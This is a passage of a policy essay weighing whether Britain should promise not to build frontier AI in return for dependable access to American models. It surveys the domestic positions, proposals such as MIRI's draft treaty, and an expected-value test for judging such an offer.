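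Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a bargain for privileged access, and it requires no promise to give up frontier AI. But a contract cannot make an American company defy an American order like the one in June. Hosting data centres in Britain is also expensive. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by Carnegie Endowment researchers that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in America, mostly because a grid connection takes ten months longer.

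They also suggest technology for checking whether the United States and China are obeying an agreement to slow AI development, including whether either is secretly training new models. AISI could lead the work, and the government could buy equipment from companies such as Amodo in Sheffield. One advantage over chips is that a treaty limiting frontier AI would increase demand for this technology. The risk is that the two countries never agree to slow down, or that they trust only their own equipment.

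### Limits for everyone

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed its campaign statement. They agreed that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and called on Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. This is less than the prohibition ControlAI wants, so an MP could sign the statement and still want a British frontier laboratory that followed strict rules.

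The campaigners argue that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, so it would be dangerous whoever built it. Enacting a ban would cost the government little. The greater burdens would be paying for inspections and losing any benefits the banned systems might have brought, though nobody can estimate either well.

Kendall rejected calls in Parliament to pause AI as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She said that retreating would leave other nations to exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. That is a strong argument against Britain stopping alone, but not against a proposal for every country to stop. The campaigners still have to explain how they would get the United States and China to agree.

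Burnham shares some of the campaigners' worry about AI that improves itself, which the Prime Minister's Office calls a "tipping point", but he has not called for a ban.

### What the government's advisers recommend

The Council for Science and Technology returned to the subject in July 2026, with a letter to Kanishka Narayan that the government published on 19 October. It warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer", as Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reported. It made four recommendations:

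- Map Britain's AI infrastructure.
- Appoint one official to coordinate decisions about investment.
- Strengthen skills, research and access to data.
- Test British models in public services, including health care and national security, while keeping access to the leading foreign systems.

The council suggested setting aside national supercomputing time for the trials and considering an open-source model that the Turing Institute had proposed. Its position is closest to that of the supporters of a smaller British model, though its earlier advice on chips also places it among those who want a part of the supply chain. It does not share BAE's ambition. The council asked ministers to decide "where dependence is acceptable", and in its last recommendation it assumed that the leading models will be foreign.

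Its advice is sensible, but ministers could follow most of it without making a hard choice. They could map infrastructure, for example, without deciding which parts to pay for. According to Times Higher Education, MPs on the science committee had asked that July for an "over-arching plan" for technological sovereignty. In October UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, also asked for one (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). The disagreement is about what the plan should include.

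### What the government pays for

The Sovereign AI fund best shows what ministers have chosen so far. It started in April 2026 with £500 million for British companies, and the government pledged another £60 million in October. Companies it supports can also get free time on the national supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day, and introductions to the British Business Bank, the state's development bank. Kendall said in April that several companies were already using the supercomputers and thirty more were in the pipeline. She also pointed to £400 million that the Ministry of Defence had reserved for British innovation.

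The fund's investments fit several of the competing positions at once:

| Company | What it does | Which position it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | AI infrastructure | Parts that other countries need |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Research led by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind | A possible British frontier developer |
| Fractile | Chips for running AI models | Parts that other countries need, and domestic capacity |

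Fractile, based in London and Bristol, is the clearest case of the state backing a supplier it also hopes to buy from. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that the two public investors joined a funding round worth more than £500 million in November. The round valued Fractile at over £5 billion, so the round's investors together bought roughly a tenth of the company, and the state bought less than that. In December, Fractile won a share of the government's first large chip order.

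Narayan said the investment would help keep the wealth from British ideas in Britain. Some of that wealth will still go abroad, because the other investors include the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint, and CapitalG, a fund owned by Google's parent company. The state's stake is too small to block a sale, so ministers would have to use the National Security and Investment Act to stop one. Foreign money also lets a £560 million fund invest in a company it could not finance alone. At Fractile's valuation, the whole fund would buy about a ninth of the company.

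So the government is making small, speculative investments rather than paying for a national frontier model. One is in Ineffable Intelligence, a British company with a small chance of reaching the frontier by another route.

### Which of these plans could survive a promise?

Most of these institutions already accept non-frontier status in practice. None of them seems to have said publicly whether Britain should make that status binding, so the last column is an inference from what each one wants.

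| Position | Accepts that others will build the leading models? | Could it accept a promise not to build them? |
|---|---|---|
| British frontier model | No | Only if "frontier" excluded models like Lumen |
| Smaller open model or laboratory | Yes | Probably, under a cap on training compute |
| Domestic capacity and allies | Yes | Probably, if joint projects stayed legal |
| Parts of the supply chain | Mostly | Probably, since chip design could continue |
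| Limits for everyone | No, because it wants nobody to build them | Yes, if the United States and China promised too |

The type of limit matters most to the Turing Institute. A small national model would fall well under a cap on compute. But if CETaS is right that clever combinations of techniques will produce the next breakthroughs, a ban based on capability could one day stop the research CETaS recommends.

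The council might be reluctant for a different reason, since its letter is about preserving Britain's ability to choose. The council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet national goals and withstand pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). A minister could follow all of its advice without ever training a frontier model and still refuse to give up the right to train one.

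Campaigners for universal limits on AI are the most likely to support a British promise to give up frontier AI, but they may also dislike the bargain most. Britain would get better access to American models in return, while American companies kept making those models more powerful. Fewer developers to monitor might reduce the danger a little, but the bargain would not prevent the outcome the campaigners fear, and it would give Britain a stake in the American programme's success.

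### Who would gain and who would lose?

Defence and intelligence agencies increasingly need the newest models for cyber defence. In November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The autumn Budget added £500 million for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The agencies would gain from a promise that brought dependable access to the best American models, but would lose if it stopped Britain training models it could fully inspect, which is what worries Williamson and BAE.

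Most British start-ups build products on other people's models, so they would gain from dependable access and lose little by promising not to compete with OpenAI. Cosine and Ineffable Intelligence would have more to lose, because the promise would limit their growth. The state has invested in Ineffable, so it would share that company's loss. Cosine also wants a £20 billion programme in which it has a direct interest. These few companies would probably lobby much harder than the hundreds that would each gain a little.

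Foreign investors would mostly care how the agreement defined "build". Fractile's backers could do well under any version that still let Britain run models, which is what the company's chips are for. A developer planning a large British data centre would be less happy if it could never use the site for training. That restriction would also weaken the deal Coleman and Lawrence have in mind, because Britain would have less to offer in exchange for access.

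Voters seem to favour limits on AI and to distrust the companies that would supply it. In a YouGov poll published in early 2025, 87 per cent of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, a campaign group, paid for the poll, and respondents did not have to weigh a ban against lost jobs or weaker defences. But in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute that March, 72 per cent also said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

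Chatham House says the British public is sceptical of most American technology companies, particularly over tax and safety, and reports growing calls to curb foreign ownership of infrastructure. The bargain could therefore be popular for limiting dangerous AI but unpopular for making hospitals rely on American companies. No pollster appears to have asked voters about this trade. Their answer would probably depend on whether they first heard it described as a safety agreement or as a deal with Donald Trump.

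## Which terms would make acceptance worth it?

Most British institutions could probably accept some kind of promise not to build frontier AI, so a lot depends on the terms. No government has proposed any terms, but several researchers have.

The most detailed terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on large training runs. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that NATO's members and China have capped training compute and asks how the cap should end. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on deterrence between the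 great powers and want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists what America could offer other countries in return for their cooperation.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Checks | Leaving | What a member gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ calculations; approval needed above 10²² | Inspectors on site, plus up to 20 challenge inspections a year at 24 hours' notice | 12 months' notice, and loss of all large groups of AI chips | The right to own and buy AI chips for permitted uses |
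| Finke | A compute cap, at a level left open | Left open | Four months' notice | A new body that decides when to raise the cap |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No compute cap for allies | Licences and location tracking for chips | No exit clause | Less danger from terrorists |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Depends on the deal | An international inspectorate, or mutual checks | Small, reversible steps at first | Money, monitored access, protection, seats in discussions |

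MIRI's limits would apply far below the frontier. Running at 40 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, Isambard-AI would pass the approval threshold in about 40 minutes and reach the ban threshold in under three days. On the same basis, Cosine's allocation for Lumen is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would forbid Cosine to use it all on one model. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because they expect better methods to make small models more capable. They allow exemptions for activities such as medicine and safety testing, and these might protect some of AISI's experiments.

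Britain would also have 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100 chips (about £375,000 worth) and move them into monitored buildings. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training above the lower threshold. A ban on research towards superintelligence would probably end much of DeepMind's work in London.

In return, Britain would get little that it lacks now. It could keep running existing models and fine-tune them with up to 10²³ calculations, so it would still have its open-weight fallback. But it would have no right to use another member's models without the owner's consent. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs the treaty, and the council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. The draft leaves room for more council members, and according to its commentary, the permanent members of the UN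 Security Council, which include Britain, will join only if it suits them. Britain could therefore reasonably hold out for a seat on the treaty council.

The exit clause is the worst part for Britain. A country that left would have to hand over or disable every large group of AI chips on its territory, so Britain would lose Isambard-AI and could no longer run even an open-weight model at scale. This makes sense if any country that built superintelligence would endanger everyone, but it leaves Britain with almost no freedom to change course later.

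Hendrycks and colleagues ask for much less. Their controls target terrorists and small pariah states, and don't cap the compute an ally may use for training. But British ministers should still worry about their idea that AI chips might need regular authorisation from the supplier to keep working. At present, the chips Britain has already bought would keep working after an American export ban, but this feature would mean someone abroad could switch them off.

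*Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closest to describing the bargain Britain might face. It suggests that America could share models one to three generations old, through a connection that America could cut at any time. The paper calls this benefit-sharing. Power-sharing, by its definition, would make the other country significantly stronger, for example by giving it a say over America's most advanced models. The paper argues that America may have to share power to persuade a country to give up its own advanced AI programme. Britain has little of its own to give up, so America would probably offer it only benefits.

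Other proposals would let Britain keep a role in frontier work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans for an international laboratory that alone could train models above a set number of calculations, 10²³ in one plan and 10²⁴ in another. British researchers could work there even if Britain gave up a national project.

### A simple test

To judge an offer, Britain should compare what it would have with the deal and without it. Seven quantities matter:

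- A is the value of access to the best American models, beyond what Britain could do with its best fallback.
- r₀ is the chance that this access lasts without a deal, and r₁ is the chance that it lasts with one.
- I is the value of the influence Britain would gain by signing.
- q is the chance that a British frontier effort succeeds, F is the value success would add, and C is the cost of trying.

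With the deal, Britain can expect r₁ × A + I. Without it, Britain can expect r₀ × A, plus whatever a frontier effort is worth. That effort is worth q × F − C if the figure is positive, and zero if it isn't, because Britain would not start a project it expected to lose by. Taking r₀ × A from both sides gives the test. Britain should accept if:

(r₁ − r₀) × A + I is greater than the larger of 0 and q × F − C

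In an invented example, A is 100, r₀ is 0.8, r₁ is 0.95 and I is 5, so the deal is worth 0.15 × 100 + 5 = 20. F is 300 and C is 20.

| Chance of success (q) | q × F − C | Value of the right to build | Value of the deal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | 0 | 20 | Accept |
| 0.15 | 25 | 25 | 20 | Refuse |

The decision changes when q, the chance that a British effort succeeds, is about 13 per cent. Two ministers who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about the deal if one puts q at 5 per cent and the other at 15 per cent, and nobody can measure q precisely enough to show which of them is right.

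Britain could easily overvalue an offer by counting access it would probably keep without a deal. If access is worth 100 and the deal raises the chance of keeping it from 80 to 95 per cent, the promise of access adds only 15. If Britain could raise r₀, the chance without a deal, to 0.9 by itself, the deal would be worth 10 instead of 20. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends roughly this for middle powers, through a mixture of their own models below the frontier and import deals with several suppliers. Of the two, only British-run models would help against an American order that covered every supplier.

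The cost and chances of a solo British effort are probably discouraging. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for a single frontier model in late 2027, and the training run is only part of the cost. A joint effort would have a better chance. According to Reed, Anton Leicht estimates that one by a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. If Britain paid a fifth, its share would be about £19 billion a year. A treaty that banned joint projects as well as national ones would therefore take away Britain's more plausible route to the frontier.

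### What if refusing made access worse?

So far r₀ has been the same whether or not America has made an offer. But an American government that wanted Britain to sign could threaten to restrict access if Britain refused. Suppose the threat cuts r₀ from 0.8 to 0.5. The deal is then worth 0.45 × 100 + 5 = 50, and Britain should accept even if q is 0.15.

Accepting would leave Britain slightly worse off than it was before the threat. With q at 0.15, it could then expect 80 from access and 25 from its own effort, or 105. Accepting gives it 95 from access and 5 from influence, or 100. The deal looks much better only because refusing would now leave Britain with 75. Ministers should therefore also compare an offer with what Britain had before anyone made it. If the offer is no better, they may still have to accept it, but they shouldn't present it to Parliament as a gain.

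America might not need to make a threat. British officials already worry about losing access, so they could assume a lower r₀ than the evidence supports. That evidence includes the events of 2026, when Washington restored access within weeks each time it was lost.

### Why would anyone pay much for the promise?

If q is 0.05, Britain loses nothing by making the promise, according to this test, so any offer worth more than zero would be an improvement. America could work this out too and offer only to raise r₀ from 0.8 to 0.81, with no added influence. That deal would be worth 1, and it would still pass Britain's test. The test sets the minimum Britain should accept, and a good negotiator would want much more.

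The most America would offer depends on how much it values Britain's promise to give up frontier AI. If a British frontier effort would probably fail anyway, the promise removes a competitor that was unlikely to exist. America can also hold back such an effort by refusing to export chips. A small offer would also make the agreement less durable, because Britain would lose little by breaking it.

The test ignores option value, because it treats q as fixed when Britain could wait and see whether its chances improve. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a new training method raises q to 0.25, and otherwise q is zero, so the average is still 0.05. If the method arrives, a British effort would be worth 0.25 × 300 − 20 = 55. If it doesn't, Britain can decline to start one. The right to build is therefore worth a fifth of 55, or 11, even though an effort started today would lose money on average.

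Britain would still accept a deal worth 20, but no longer one worth 1. America also has a reason to offer more, because the promise would bind Britain in the case where it might succeed. If America waited until the new method arrived, it would have to offer at least 55. This argument works only if Britain keeps enough researchers and compute to use the method, because otherwise q stays near zero regardless of what is invented.

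DeepMind's location is a weaker reply. A ban on frontier research would put London jobs at risk, so Britain would want more in return. But Google could move the work to California, and the frontier would advance about as fast as before. The ban would therefore make a deal less likely while adding little to the value of Britain's promise. Britain would do better to insist on the location test and keep the researchers.

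The example Britain would set is worth more to America than Britain's promise alone. If other middle powers followed Britain in signing, America would get several promises at once. But those countries would expect similar terms, so America might hesitate to offer Britain generous ones.

Chatham House advises countries to negotiate partnerships with frontier companies in which they exchange specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. Britain could offer safety testing and chip design in such a deal without promising anything about frontier AI. It therefore shouldn't let a negotiator count the same access as the return for both the testing and a promise to give up frontier AI.

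### Making access harder to withdraw

Better safeguards would raise r₁ or soften the effects of a cut-off. Treaty status would help somewhat, but the 1958 nuclear agreement lets either side refuse a transfer and AUKUS lets Washington exclude technology, so Britain would also need more practical protection.

A notice period would be useful because the June 2026 order took effect within hours. Finke recommends four months' notice for a country leaving an AI agreement, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. That would give members time to respond if an outsider started catching up. MIRI's draft requires a year. Both periods apply to leaving the limits, but Britain should also ask for notice before America can withdraw access. Four months might be enough for a bank to test another model and switch to it, but a hospital trust could easily need a year.

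America would probably insist on a right to suspend a dangerous model immediately. Britain could agree if the previous model stayed available throughout the notice period. Anthropic kept its older models running in June, so this is a realistic request. Access to the previous model would protect most hospitals and businesses, but cyber defenders would still lose the model they most needed.

Forethought, a research organisation, also suggests that countries host data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. This guarantee could stop a company from favouring other customers when chips are scarce. The arrangement would protect Britain from an order like the one in June only if British staff ran the servers and held a working copy of the weights.

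The best safeguard would be a stored copy of each new model's weights. An American developer could keep the copy in a secure British facility, under an agreement that let Britain run it if normal access stopped. The copy would age, but it would be up to date when a cut-off began, which is when Britain would need it most. Developers would resist because someone might steal the weights. Washington might also see the arrangement as sharing power, since it could not take the model back.

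Britain can already store open-weight models without America's agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, because a government may restrict open models too. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models at home for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain could afford that, but it would not cover every business that uses AI.

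A better fallback also makes the deal less valuable. If open-weight models became good enough to cut A from 100 to 50, the deal in the example would be worth 12.5 instead of 20. Britain should therefore build its fallback before it negotiates. It would then be safer with or without a deal, and could more credibly refuse a poor offer. It should also refuse any clause requiring it to use only American models. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington, so British negotiators should expect a similar request.

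### Releasing Britain if access stops

If America withdrew access, Britain would want to be free of its own promise, but it could not count on general treaty law to release it. When a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties usually allows a country to withdraw only if all the parties agree or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A country can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen it. After what happened in June 2026, Britain could hardly claim that a cut-off was unforeseen.

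If America restricted Britain's access to frontier models, Britain could argue that America had broken the treaty. But the treaty would probably allow restrictions for national security, so America could say that it had kept to the terms. Britain needs a clause that doesn't depend on who is to blame. For example, its promise to give up frontier AI could lapse automatically if it lost access to the newest models for more than 30 days in any year, whatever the reason.

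The June order lasted 18 days, too short to trigger such a clause. AISI's 40-day interruption would have triggered it if the clause covered testers. America would not agree to a limit of a few days, which would release Britain over brief disputes that did little damage. A limit of a year would keep Britain bound during the kind of cut-off it most feared.

Releasing Britain from its promise would deter America only if Britain still had the means to build frontier AI. Britain should therefore keep the right to own large amounts of compute and to do research while the promise is in force. This is another reason to reject MIRI's exit clause, which would take away Britain's chips just as it regained the right to use them. Release would also be a stronger deterrent if it applied to every other country that had signed on the same terms, because together they might be able to afford a frontier project.

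### A limit on Britain alone, or on everyone?

If Britain alone gave up frontier AI, American and Chinese developers would keep improving their models, so access would become more valuable and losing it would hurt more. The world would be little safer, because Britain is unlikely to build the most dangerous systems anyway. Britain would be relying almost entirely on the access, money and influence it received in return.

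A cap that also applied to the United States and China would change nearly every number in the test. Their models would improve more slowly, so open-weight models could catch up, and A would shrink because dependable access to the newest American model isn't worth much if a free one is nearly as good. DeepMind's researchers would also have less reason to leave London for California, since American laboratories would be under the same limits.

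Britain would then be signing mainly for safety, which the test so far leaves out. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If ministers believed the chance was even 1 per cent, a treaty that removed most of the danger would be worth far more to Britain than any access deal. They would also have to believe that the treaty would work, because inspectors might miss a secret project or researchers might find a way to build dangerous models below the cap.

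The test should count only the safety that Britain's own signature adds. If the United States and China would limit themselves anyway, Britain would get most of the benefit without signing. It might even be tempted to stay out, because a frontier that had stopped moving would be easier to catch up with. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this by normally denying AI chips to non-members, and it allows members to sabotage or attack projects aimed at superintelligence. Those penalties would reduce both r₀ and q, so Britain would probably have to sign. It would also have better reasons to sign than if only its access were threatened, because every other country would be under the same cap, which a British refusal could eventually undermine.

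Influence would matter more under a general limit than in an access deal, where Britain could treat a seat on an oversight body as a useful extra. Under MIRI's draft, an American and Chinese council could lower the training cap, widen the research ban or limit chip production without British consent. Britain should ask for a vote on any change that adds to its obligations, and for inspections that apply equally in the United States and China.

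A general limit is the better bargain for Britain, but it is much harder to get. Trump has rejected global control of AI, and China has not agreed to a cap either. Britain might therefore be asked to accept a limit first, in return for a promise that the great powers would negotiate their own later. The nuclear powers made a similar promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still have their weapons.

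Britain's promise could lapse after five years unless the United States and China had accepted a cap by then. Finke similarly recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Developers might spend the last year preparing to start again, but Britain would not be bound indefinitely by a limit that the two leading powers had never accepted.
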